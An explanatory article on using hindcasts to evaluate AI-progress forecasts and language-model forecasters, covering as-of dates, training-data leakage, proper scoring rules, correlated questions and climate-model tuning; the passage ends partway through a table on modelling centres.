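# Testing AI progress forecasts and language-model forecasters on past outcomes

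## What is a hindcast, and what can be tested with one?

A hindcast is a forecast for a period that has already passed. The forecaster, which may be a person, a set of equations or a computer program, uses only information that existed at a chosen past date, and an examiner compares the forecast with what happened. The IPCC (2018), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines the term this way in its glossary. It adds that one reason to make many hindcasts is that a system's average skill on them is a guide to the skill one might expect of it in the future.

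Hindcasting is routine in weather and climate prediction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) calls its hindcasts re-forecasts. *Use of ERA5 reanalysis to initialise re‑forecasts proves beneficial*, by Vitart, Balsamo and colleagues, describes them as forecasts produced today but started from a past date. Financial analysts similarly run trading strategies on old prices and call this a "backtest". Machine-learning researchers have borrowed that word, and some forecasters say "pastcast". ICPAC, an East African climate centre, uses "hindcast" more loosely. Its *Glossary* defines the term as any model run of a historical period that takes in no observations during the run. That definition doesn't limit what the modellers knew when they built the model, so a run can satisfy it and still be a poor test of forecasting.

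Outside meteorology, researchers now use hindcasts to test forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) and forecasts made by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Forecasts of AI progress include surveys of people's expectations, written scenarios, and quantitative models that extend a trend. To get a forecast from a language model, a researcher gives it a question about a coming election or a share price, and it returns a probability. Some researchers have concluded that language models already match or beat human forecasters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) urges caution about such conclusions, largely because of how people ran the tests.

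### The date, the information and the outcome

The as-of date is the past date from which a hindcast starts, and choosing it takes some care. In December 2024, AI Digest was running its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which asked people what they expected of AI by the end of 2025. One question was about SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI systems on 500 software problems from real projects. The best score was 55% until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 71.7%, while the survey was still open. A forecast "from the end of 2024" could therefore start from either score, depending on the week. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, AI Digest's update on the survey, reports that people who answered after the announcement were generally more bullish.

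The second ingredient is a rule that the forecaster may not see anything that became available after the as-of date. A fact often becomes available later than the date it describes. The survey also asked about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave $4.7 billion as the current figure, but OpenAI's share of that number dated from August 2024. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of the survey by the research group Epoch AI, estimates with hindsight that the figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. A hindcast from December 2024 that starts at $6.4 billion may therefore contain information that no forecaster had at the time.

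Finally, a hindcast needs an outcome that the examiner already knows. For SWE-bench Verified, the outcome was 80.9%. Other questions in the survey had less clear outcomes. Epoch AI changed the result for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. A question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

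### Why forecasters do not simply wait

The alternative to a hindcast is a live test, in which forecasters record their answers before the outcomes occur. Paleka and colleagues call it the gold standard but point out that it can take months or years. Testing a ten-year forecast this way means waiting ten years for the outcome.

A forecaster may be out of use by the time its long-range forecasts can be checked. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared climate projections from 1970 onwards with the temperatures that followed. Some of those projections were valuable because they could be checked against decades of later observations, but newer models had made virtually all of them operationally obsolete. Language models become obsolete much faster. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, Anthropic released the model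 on 1 September 2026 and guarantees its availability only until 1 September 2027. Anthropic already lists a successor. A live test of whether a current model can forecast five years ahead cannot be expected to finish while the model is still in use.

Hindcasts also supply more cases. El Niño is a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) notes that there have been only a handful of major events of each kind since people began to forecast them in the 1980s and 1990s. That is too few to say much about a forecasting method. ECMWF has the same difficulty with its seasonal forecasts. Its *Creation of S-M-Climate* says the real-time samples for one system are "far too small" to establish the system's true performance. The centre therefore reruns the system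 from the same calendar date in each of the 36 years from 1981 to 2016. It makes 25 runs from each date, with slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 900.

Hindcasts allow many tests, but under easier conditions than real forecasting. Risbey and colleagues use the term "artificial skill" for success in a hindcast that a real forecast could not attain, for instance because the hindcast used data that a real forecaster would not yet have had. How much artificial skill is possible depends on the design of the test.

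### Three designs

Suppose someone in 2026 wants to know how well people or programs could have predicted in December 2024 what the best SWE-bench Verified score would be at the end of 2025. There are three different ways to find out.

| Design | What the examiner does | Who or what might already have the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Archived forecast | Finds a forecast that someone recorded in December 2024 and scores it | No forecaster; only the examiner, who decides which old forecasts to score |
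| Refitted model | Fits equations to scores up to December 2024 and runs them forward a year | The modeller who chooses the equations |
| Language model asked about the past | Asks a trained model for the score as if 2025 lay ahead | The model itself, and any documents it can search |

**Archived forecasts** can be scored once the outcomes are known. In AI Digest's survey of 421 people, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, about seven points too high. For FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems where o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24%, the median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. Strictly speaking, the survey was a live test that was scored late. The respondents could not have known the outcomes, so hindsight on their part cannot explain a good score.

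Hindsight can still affect which forecasts get scored. Enough people made guesses in 2024 that anyone looking for good forecasts from that year in 2026 will find some. Surveys that ask everyone the same questions and report the median largely avoid this problem, as do forecasters who publicly commit to being scored. One survey respondent registered predictions on 13 December 2024 and later compared them with the results in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The predictions were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

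The drawback is that the archive holds only forecasts that people happened to record, so it has none from methods invented in 2026 and little about questions nobody thought to ask.

A hindcast can test a quantitative model from any past date for which data exist, by refitting the model to the data up to that date. In a deliberately simple model, the odds of success on the benchmark (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) grow by a constant factor every year. The modeller estimates this factor from scores up to December 2024. Suppose the estimate is 3.5, a value chosen here only for illustration. A score of 55% means odds of 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 4.28 a year later, which is a score of 81%, almost exactly the actual result.

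If the forecast starts from o3's 71.7% instead, the odds rise from 2.53 to 8.87 in a year, which gives a forecast of 90%. The rule and the growth factor are the same, and the starting point is only a few weeks later. Neither calculation uses data from 2025, but a modeller working in 2026 has seen the 80.9% and can sincerely find reasons to prefer the earlier starting point. Hindsight can also affect the choice of curve. Epoch AI calculated that 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one of the models it has run, which would make a sensible ceiling for the curve, but nobody had that number in 2024.

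Fitting a model means setting its numbers, such as the growth factor, so that its output matches some data. Selecting means comparing several candidates (curves, starting points, ceilings) and keeping one. Testing means scoring the chosen candidate on out-of-sample data, which played no part in the fitting or the selection. A modeller who fits twenty curves to scores from before 2025 and reports the one that lands nearest the 2025 score of 80.9% has used that score for selection, so testing the curve requires scores from 2026.

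Climate scientists know the problem well. Hausfather and colleagues caution that modellers do not always develop hindcasts independently of tuning, the adjustment of a model's uncertain parameters to match observations. Risbey and colleagues describe a subtler case. Every climate model has a systematic error, which forecasters subtract before they publish. Good practice is to estimate the error over one period, such as 1982 to 1998, and test the corrected forecasts over another, such as 1999 to 2015. Many studies instead estimate it over the test years, so they correct forecasts partly with observations made after those forecasts began. Risbey and colleagues call any such method "unfair" because a real forecaster could not use it.

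When the forecaster is a language model, it may already contain the answer because of how developers train it. A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text from the web, books and computer code. The model predicts each next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Over many repetitions, the parameters come to encode much of what the text says about the world, including who won which election and which system got which score. Developers then refine the model by training it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and practice tasks. After that, the parameters usually stay fixed.

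A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends, according to the developer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The examiner could tell each model that it is December 2024 and ask it to predict the best SWE-bench Verified score a year later.

Claude Fable 5 may have the final result, 80.9%, in its training text, and telling it to pretend that it is 2024 does not remove that knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cannot have the final result, but its training text runs eight months into the year it is supposed to forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which a forecasting group scores its own scenario, puts the best score by mid-2025 at 74.5%. A model whose training text includes that score has an easier task than anyone had in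 December 2024. Claude Opus 3 has neither problem, but its training text ends sixteen months before the as-of date, so it does not cover o3 or the benchmark itself, which OpenAI introduced only in 2024.

Ideally, the examiner would use a model whose training data ends at the as-of date, but few questions will have such a model. Paleka and colleagues also treat the published cutoff as a guide to what a model contains rather than a guarantee, partly because developers may keep collecting data for later rounds of training after the main body of text is complete.

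Retrieval can give an older model newer information. A search program looks through a collection of documents, such as a news archive, and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. With articles up to December 2024, Claude Opus 3 could start from 71.7%, as many of the survey's respondents did. This is legitimate as long as the search returns only what people could have read by the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues found that ordinary search engines do not enforce this reliably, because a page can change for years and keep its original date.

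Fitting, selecting and testing remain separate steps for a language model, but the developer has already done much of the fitting, on text that outsiders usually cannot inspect. Selection happens whenever a researcher tries several wordings of a question and keeps the one that scores best on past events. If the researcher also trains the model on old forecasting questions, those questions need to be split by date, with every training question earlier than every test question. A random split, which works for most machine learning, could train the model on who won a general election and then test it on who won the earlier primary, which it could infer from the general election result.

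## How is forecasting skill scored?

A scoring rule compares a forecast with the outcome and gives it a number. Most of the forecasts researchers collect from language models are probabilities for yes-or-no questions. The most common rule for these is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The Brier score of a stated probability p is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Examiners average the scores over all the questions. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always saying 0.5.

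The logarithmic score is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. As with the Brier score, lower is better, though some authors drop the minus sign, which makes higher better. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a probability of 0.1, the Brier score is 0.81 and the logarithmic score is 2.3 (using natural logarithms). If the forecaster gave it 0.001, the scores are 0.998 and 6.9. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the forecaster gave a probability of 0 to something that happened.

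The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but a worse logarithmic score, infinite against 0.587. Researchers often avoid infinite scores by raising any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001.

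Many questions about AI progress ask for a quantity. If the forecast is a single number, squared error does the job: the difference between forecast and outcome, squared. If the forecast is a whole probability distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and the second term is 1 if the outcome y is x or less and 0 otherwise. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the CRPS is the Brier score for the question "will it be x or less?", added up over every possible x. For a single-number forecast, it equals the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who forecast exactly 88% for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025, when the outcome was 80.9%, would have a CRPS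 of 7.1. Someone who thought 80%, 88% and 96% equally likely would have the same central forecast but a CRPS of about 4.1, because their forecast allowed for other outcomes.

*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises CRPS for favouring outcomes near the middle of the forecast distribution, however little probability the forecaster put there. Suppose a forecaster says that a score will be either 80 or 90, with equal chances. The CRPS is 2.5 if the outcome is 80, and also 2.5 if it is 85, which the forecaster had ruled out. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because it depends only on the probability given to what happened.

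### Why honest probabilities should score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by stating something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if anything else has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but says f. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster has no control over it. The second term is zero only if f equals p, so the Brier score is strictly proper, as are the logarithmic score and CRPS.

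Accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, is not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes 0.6 gets the same accuracy by saying 0.51 or 0.99, so the rule never penalizes an honest forecast but doesn't reward it over others on the same side of 50%. Accuracy is also a poor measure of skill at forecasting unlikely events, because answering "no" to every question is 80% accurate if two in ten resolve yes. Paleka and colleagues accept accuracy as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

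Absolute error, the distance |f − y| between forecast and outcome, is a poor score because it rewards exaggeration. For an event with probability 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.3. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, as a percentage. They first wrote that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. Readers pointed out that on a single question the index is just 1 minus the absolute error, and the team published a correction in March 2026. Their simulation suggests that the incentive to exaggerate nearly vanishes by ten independent questions.

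All strictly proper rules agree that the true probabilities are the best forecast, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that no amount of data removes this disagreement. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model on 7,076 past questions, using a different scoring rule as the reward for each copy. On 965 other questions, the copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score (0.1648, against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the logarithmic score), but the copy trained on the logarithmic score had the better logarithmic score (0.513 against 0.519). These differences are small compared with the improvement over the untrained model, which had a Brier score of 0.186, but they are large enough to change which copy ranks first.

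### Skill against a reference

A Brier score of 0.04 means little until one knows how hard the questions were. The skill score compares it with the score of a simple reference forecast on the same questions:

skill = 1 − S / S_ref

If two of ten questions resolve yes, a forecaster who always says 0.2 has a Brier score of (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. A forecaster who says 0.6 on those two and 0.1 on the other eight scores (2 × 0.16 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.04. The second forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75 relative to the base rate, which is how often such events happen. Relative to a forecast of 0.5 on every question, which always scores 0.25, it is 1 − 0.04/0.25 = 0.84. The skill score therefore depends on the reference forecast. Climate scientists use the same formula for their hindcasts.

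The base rate of 0.2 also uses some hindsight, since nobody knew in advance that exactly two questions in ten would resolve yes. In a hindcast, the reference forecast must also use only information available by the as-of date, so its base rate should come from earlier questions.

Other reference forecasts suit other questions. "No change" predicts that the latest value will persist. It is hard to beat for a slow-moving quantity over a few weeks, but easy to beat for a benchmark score that is climbing fast. A trend line is harder to beat for forecasts of AI progress, but somebody has to choose the curve and the starting point. The survey question on SWE-bench Verified shows how much these choices matter. The median forecast was 7.1 points too high, a squared error of about 50. The trend lines in this table use the earlier illustrative rule that the odds grow 3.5-fold a year.

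| Reference | Its forecast | Its error, in points | Skill of the survey median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 55% | 55% | 25.9 | 0.92 |
| No change from 71.7% | 71.7% | 9.2 | 0.40 |
| Trend line from 71.7% | 90% | 9.0 | 0.37 |
| Trend line from 55% | 81% | 0.2 | below −1,000 |

One question can't establish a forecaster's skill, and the last row is absurd because the reference happened to match the outcome almost exactly. Such flukes average out over many questions, but we would still have to choose between the first two rows.

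*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect on thousands of questions. The researchers asked 24 language models to forecast events in simulated worlds, including a city-building game, a strategy game and an epidemic. They replayed each world about 1,000 times to estimate the true probability q of each event, then scored each forecast f by (f − q)², which removes the luck of a single outcome. On the city's mid-range questions, those with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, 23 of the 24 models beat a constant 0.5, but only 17 beat the base rate from other simulated cities. In the epidemic, 19 models beat a forecast that copied the typical change from other outbreaks, and 7 beat a simple set of textbook epidemic equations. On the strategy game's mid-range questions, the best model scored 0.103, worse than the base rate's 0.074, which gives a skill of about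 −0.4.

For real events the strongest reference is often the crowd, meaning the average forecast on a prediction platform or the price in a prediction market. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, who want to measure what leaked knowledge adds to a score, use the crowd-anchored Brier improvement:

s = (c − y)² − (p − y)²

Here c is the crowd's probability, p is the model's, and s is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's. If c is 0.40, p is 0.25 and the event doesn't happen, s is 0.16 − 0.0625, or about +0.10. If the event happens, s is about −0.20. A positive average s means the model beats the crowd, and dividing that average by the crowd's average Brier score gives the skill score against the crowd.

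Crowd forecasts are hard to beat. Half of the questions in ForecastBench, an ongoing live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see a recent crowd price for each of these. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market on these questions, and none scored significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. The comparison is slightly harsh because the price used for scoring was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. But the benchmark's own baseline models also did worse than the older price. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index when they saw it and 51.5 when they didn't, while submitting it unchanged would have scored 70.9. A model with a good raw score may therefore have added nothing to the price, or made it worse.

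### Three ways to misread a score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to explain why good forecasting takes more than calibration. Suppose forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster is clearly more useful but less well calibrated, because one of the five cardinals given 10% wins, a rate of 20%, and none of the 95 given 0.5% does.

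Proper scores rank the two forecasts correctly. The informed forecast has a Brier score of 0.0085 and the uniform one 0.0099, where lower is better. Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty of the events themselves. These are 0, 0 and 0.0099 for the uniform forecaster, and roughly 0.0005, 0.0019 and 0.0099 for the informed one. The informed forecaster gains much more from discrimination than it loses from miscalibration, but a calibration figure reported alone would show only the loss.

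Averaging Brier scores over questions with different base rates can also mislead. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a test has 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but only states the base rate for the coin flips, and scores 0.125 overall. Another only states the base rate for the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin flips, and scores about 0.1 overall. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score, although the first was perfect on half the test. If the skill scores are calculated separately for each kind of question and then averaged, the first forecaster wins by 0.5 to 0.2.

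Which ranking is better depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone worried about rare catastrophes may prefer the logarithmic score. The Brier score penalizes the error of forecasting 5% when the true probability is 1% exactly as much as the error of forecasting 54% when it is 50%, but the logarithmic score penalizes the first error about eight times as much as the second. Lee and colleagues use the logarithmic score on rare events for much the same purpose, and all 24 of their models overestimated the probability of those events.

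The mix of questions also matters when forecasters answer different ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. They acknowledge that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) depends heavily on this adjustment, because the two had no questions in common. The superforecasters answered theirs in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 is a model from February 2025.

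Finally, the recorded outcomes can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite disputed resolutions on the prediction market Polymarket, and error rates of 1% to 5% in a dataset whose questions were resolved by an automated search. If 5% of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round, an event with a true chance of 1% is recorded as happening 5.9% of the time. A forecast of 5.9% then has a better expected score than the correct forecast of 1%. Errors affect the logarithmic score most, since one wrong record can lower a confident forecaster's score by more than dozens of good forecasts raise it. For questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Paleka and colleagues prove that a forecaster improves the expected logarithmic score by keeping forecasts between 2η/(1 + 2η) and 1 minus that value, where η is the error rate. At a 5% error rate, the limits are about 9% and 91%.

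### Many questions, little evidence

Questions in a forecasting test often share causes, so a test with 1,000 questions can provide much less evidence than that number suggests. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox by the end of 2024. All 15 answers depended on how widely the disease spread, so together they provide more evidence of forecasting skill than one independent question would, but far less than 15 would.

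Metaculus tried to correct for this in a 2024 tournament for forecasting bots by giving related questions less weight. In a group of N logically linked questions, each gets a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. Metaculus acknowledges that the weights are partly a matter of judgment, and the ranking depended heavily on them. With the weights applied, one bot rose from 13th to 6th and another, with more than 100 forecasts, fell from 18th to 36th.

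Confidence intervals also need to account for related questions. The bootstrap, a common method, draws questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average score. Doing this thousands of times shows how much the average varies. Drawing questions one by one treats them as independent, which makes the interval too narrow when they are related. A cluster bootstrap instead draws whole groups of related questions. Zhang and Stadie group their 1,646 questions by platform and by the month in which they resolved. Four platforms and about 25 months give at most roughly 100 groups, a more cautious measure of the evidence than the number of questions. Even this may overstate the evidence, because an election can affect questions on every platform for a year.

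### Winning by betting

Shared causes also let a reckless forecaster beat an honest one. In a hindcast from September 2024 with questions about American politics in 2025, the presidential election influences dozens of the answers. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under either winner and averages the two. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain. If the guess is right, the gambler scores better on nearly every question.

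Paleka and colleagues use a coin example to show how gambling can win a forecasting contest. A hidden fair coin decides whether all later flips land heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. One gambler always forecasts 2/3, another always forecasts 1/3, and an honest forecaster says 1/2. Either way, one gambler has an expected logarithmic score of 0.64 per flip and the other 0.87, while the honest forecaster has 0.69 (lower is better). The gamblers do worse on average, at 0.75, but one of them almost always finishes first. A strictly proper score doesn't prevent this, because it makes honesty the best way to get a good expected score, not the best way to finish first. The winner of one 2022 forecasting contest said he had structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning".

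Even if nobody intends it, a leaderboard with enough models will include some that happen to lean toward the right answers on the questions that mattered that year, so the top entry is likely to look better than it is. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* gives a human example. Its author did very well on a dozen questions by being much more confident than the crowd that the events wouldn't happen, and admits to having been lucky that none did. Counting someone's best finishes rewards this sort of overconfidence.

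As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several disjoint periods, each with its own as-of date. Changing only the period in which the questions resolve isn't enough. Two tests that both start in September 2024 depend on the same election, even if one covers early 2025 and the other late 2025. If the second test starts in 2025, the election result is already known, so forecasters can't gain by betting on it. In the coin example, a gambler who faces three separate hidden coins beats the honest forecaster overall only by guessing all three correctly, which has a one in eight chance.

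Modellers can usually test a quantitative model over several periods by refitting it from several dates. This is much harder with language models, because only the time between a model's knowledge cutoff and the present is reasonably safe from leakage. Paleka and colleagues show that this window is getting shorter as developers release models sooner after their cutoffs. It may be long enough for only one test period, and one big event can dominate the results.

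## Why is a match with the past weak evidence for a model tuned to it?

Climate scientists disagree about how strongly a good match with the past supports a model that was tuned to produce it. All climate models need tuning, and several modelling centres have published how they tuned theirs.

### Why climate models need tuning

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. The boxes are typically 25 to 300 km wide, according to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017). Most clouds are far smaller, so the model can't calculate them from the laws of motion. It uses a parameterization, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a box from quantities such as humidity and temperature.

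These formulas contain numbers that nobody knows exactly. One sets the humidity at which clouds start to form, another how fast ice crystals fall, and another how much a rising cloud mixes with the air around it. Many correspond to nothing that can be measured directly. Small changes in these numbers can greatly affect a model's global temperature. Clouds cool the Earth by about 20 watts per square metre, and a change of 1 watt per square metre in the energy balance typically shifts the model's temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C.

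Developers first calibrate individual formulas, for instance against detailed simulations of a few clouds. They then tune each component. For the atmosphere, they usually fix the sea surface at observed temperatures, run the model for several years, and compare the energy entering at the top of the atmosphere with the energy leaving. If too much stays in, they change a cloud parameter and rerun the model. Finally, they join the atmosphere to the ocean, land and sea ice, check the whole system, and adjust again if necessary. Improving one feature often makes another worse, so developers have to decide which errors matter most.

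Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 climate modelling centres in 2014, and 22 said they adjusted parameters. Seventy percent called the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere a decisive target, more than chose any other.

### Tuning to an average and tuning to a trend

The energy balance describes the average climate. Getting it right stops the simulated temperature from drifting when nothing is pushing it up or down, but doesn't directly determine how much the model will warm as carbon dioxide rises. A centre that tunes only to averages can therefore use the warming since the 19th century as a test. The test isn't fully independent of the tuning, because the same cloud parameters affect both the energy balance and the warming.

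Trends are also less reliable targets than averages. Schmidt, Bader and colleagues point out in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six U.S. modeling centers* that scientists have had to correct estimates of early 20th-century temperature change and past ocean warming. A developer who matches such a trend too closely may copy measurement errors into the model.

Developers can also use a trend without adjusting a parameter to match it. Hourdin and colleagues describe a range of methods. Some developers stop changing a sensitive parameter because the match with past warming already looks good. Others choose which processes to include with the warming record in mind. The most explicit method is to adjust the model until it warms by the right amount.

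In *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (2020), Mauritsen and Roeckner write that while the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg was preparing an earlier model, MPI-ESM, it left alone the parameters that it thought would change how clouds respond to warming. It also saw little reason to add some effects of air pollution on clouds, because the simulated warming seemed reasonable without them. The warming record influenced both decisions, but neither would appear in a list of tuned parameters.

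### Bringing a model down from 7°C to 3°C

The institute had to tune its next model openly. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles and stays there, was about 3.5°C in MPI-ESM. In 2013, after correcting programming errors in the atmospheric part of the model, the developers found that sensitivity had risen to about 7°C. In the corrected model, low tropical clouds, which reflect sunlight, disappeared quickly as the climate warmed, causing further warming.

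MPI-ESM had already warmed more than the real world during the 20th century, so the new version was bound to do worse. The developers didn't want to put the errors back. They could have offset some of the warming with stronger cooling from aerosols, the small airborne particles that reflect sunlight and change clouds, but at the time they had no plans to add such effects. Instead, they decided to lower the climate sensitivity, with a target of 3°C. They discussed rejecting any value above 4°C and think they would also have rejected any value below 2°C.

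Measuring a model's sensitivity the usual way takes weeks or months, because the simulated ocean needs hundreds or thousands of years to settle before the experiment starts. The developers used a shortcut. They ran the atmosphere alone twice, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4°C warmer, and measured how much more energy the planet lost to space for each degree of warming. This quantity is called the feedback, written λ. A planet that sheds less energy per degree has to warm more to regain its balance, so halving λ doubles the sensitivity:

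new sensitivity ≈ 3.5°C × (old λ / new λ)

The two runs could finish overnight, so the developers could check the sensitivity after every change. The most effective change was to make shallow tropical clouds mix more strongly with the surrounding air. This largely removed the excess at first, but after other changes the sensitivity rose back to nearly 5°C. The developers identified the parameters responsible, but the retuned model had too little sea ice and too little rain over tropical land. A change to the clouds that form beneath layers of warm air finally gave an acceptable compromise, with a sensitivity of about 2.8°C.

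Mauritsen and Roeckner then compared simulations of the period since 1850 with the temperature record, and on average the two agreed very well. This shows that the tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that the model responds correctly to carbon dioxide, because the developers had chosen its response to get that agreement.

Gavin Schmidt, who led the study of six U.S. centres, commented on the case in *Tuning in to climate models* (2016), a RealClimate blog post. He thought it was probably justified to avoid a sensitivity of 7°C, which other evidence rules out, but not to tune to a specific value. Mauritsen and Roeckner answer that they aimed to match the warming record and changed the sensitivity to do so.

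### How two errors can cancel

A model can also match past warming because it has two errors that offset each other. The warming depends on the forcing, which is the outside push on the climate in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases provide a positive forcing and aerosols a negative one. For a forcing F that grows gradually, the warming is approximately

warming ≈ F / (λ + u)

where λ is again the extra energy lost to space per degree, here as a positive number, and u measures how strongly heat uptake by the deep ocean holds back surface warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner's values give u = 0.96. The table applies the formula to their values for two models, assuming a greenhouse forcing of 3 watts today and 6 at some future date.

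| | Sensitivity about 3°C, weak aerosol cooling | Sensitivity about 7°C, strong aerosol cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback λ | 1.65 | 0.85 |
| Aerosol forcing | −0.65 | −1.5 |
| Warming so far | 0.90°C | 0.83°C |
| Future warming, same aerosols | 2.0°C | 2.5°C |
| Future warming, no aerosols | 2.3°C | 3.3°C |

The two models give almost the same result today but differ by a full degree in a future with clean air. The real gap would be larger, because the formula leaves out a term that adds to the warming as temperatures rise, especially in the sensitive model. Air-quality rules make such a future plausible, since they reduce aerosols while carbon dioxide accumulates.

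Mauritsen and Roeckner tested high climate sensitivity combined with stronger aerosol cooling in a simple model with one surface layer and one deep-ocean layer, not in the full climate model. With a sensitivity of 7°C and unchanged aerosols, the simple model warmed about 0.5°C more than the real world. Stronger aerosol cooling corrected the total warming but made the model too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off, while greenhouse forcing kept rising. The timing of past warming is therefore a harder test than the total.

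Even the timing isn't conclusive. Mauritsen and Roeckner note that a larger u, which also holds back past warming, could hide a high sensitivity without making the timing fit worse. The rate at which the planet is gaining energy also barely separates their two cases. It was 0.76 watts per square metre in one and 0.80 in the other, against an observed value of 0.71 ± 0.10.

Tuning can also improve a match by making part of the model worse. Hourdin and colleagues describe CM3, a climate model from the U.S. Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, which warmed too little over the 20th century because its aerosols had too strong an effect on clouds. After the model was finished, researchers found they could get more realistic warming by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but the size they needed was below what observations support.

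It's unclear how often developers have balanced errors in this way. In 2007, Jeffrey Kiehl found that climate models with higher sensitivity tended to have weaker total forcing, as one would expect if developers had tuned them to the same record. Schmidt and colleagues doubt this explanation. They put the correlation between sensitivity and aerosol forcing at only 0.24 in the models Kiehl studied and 0.19 in the next generation. They add that any group of models that match the record would have to show such a trade-off, even if no one had tuned them to it.

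### What the modelling centres do

In the 2014 survey, 35% of centres called 20th-century warming a very important or decisive target, and 30% said they wouldn't consider it at all during development. Schmidt and colleagues found that none of the six U.S. centres tuned directly to the temperature trend, but several used it indirectly. *Assessment of large-scale indices of surface temperature during the historical period* (Bodas-Salcedo, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) describes practice at the UK Met Office and other centres.

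| Centre | How it used past warming |
|---|---|
| Max Planck Institute, Germany | Lowered the model's sensitivity to improve the match |
| GFDL, U.S. | Kept the ratio of forcing to sensitivity close to that of an older model that had warmed by a reasonable amount |
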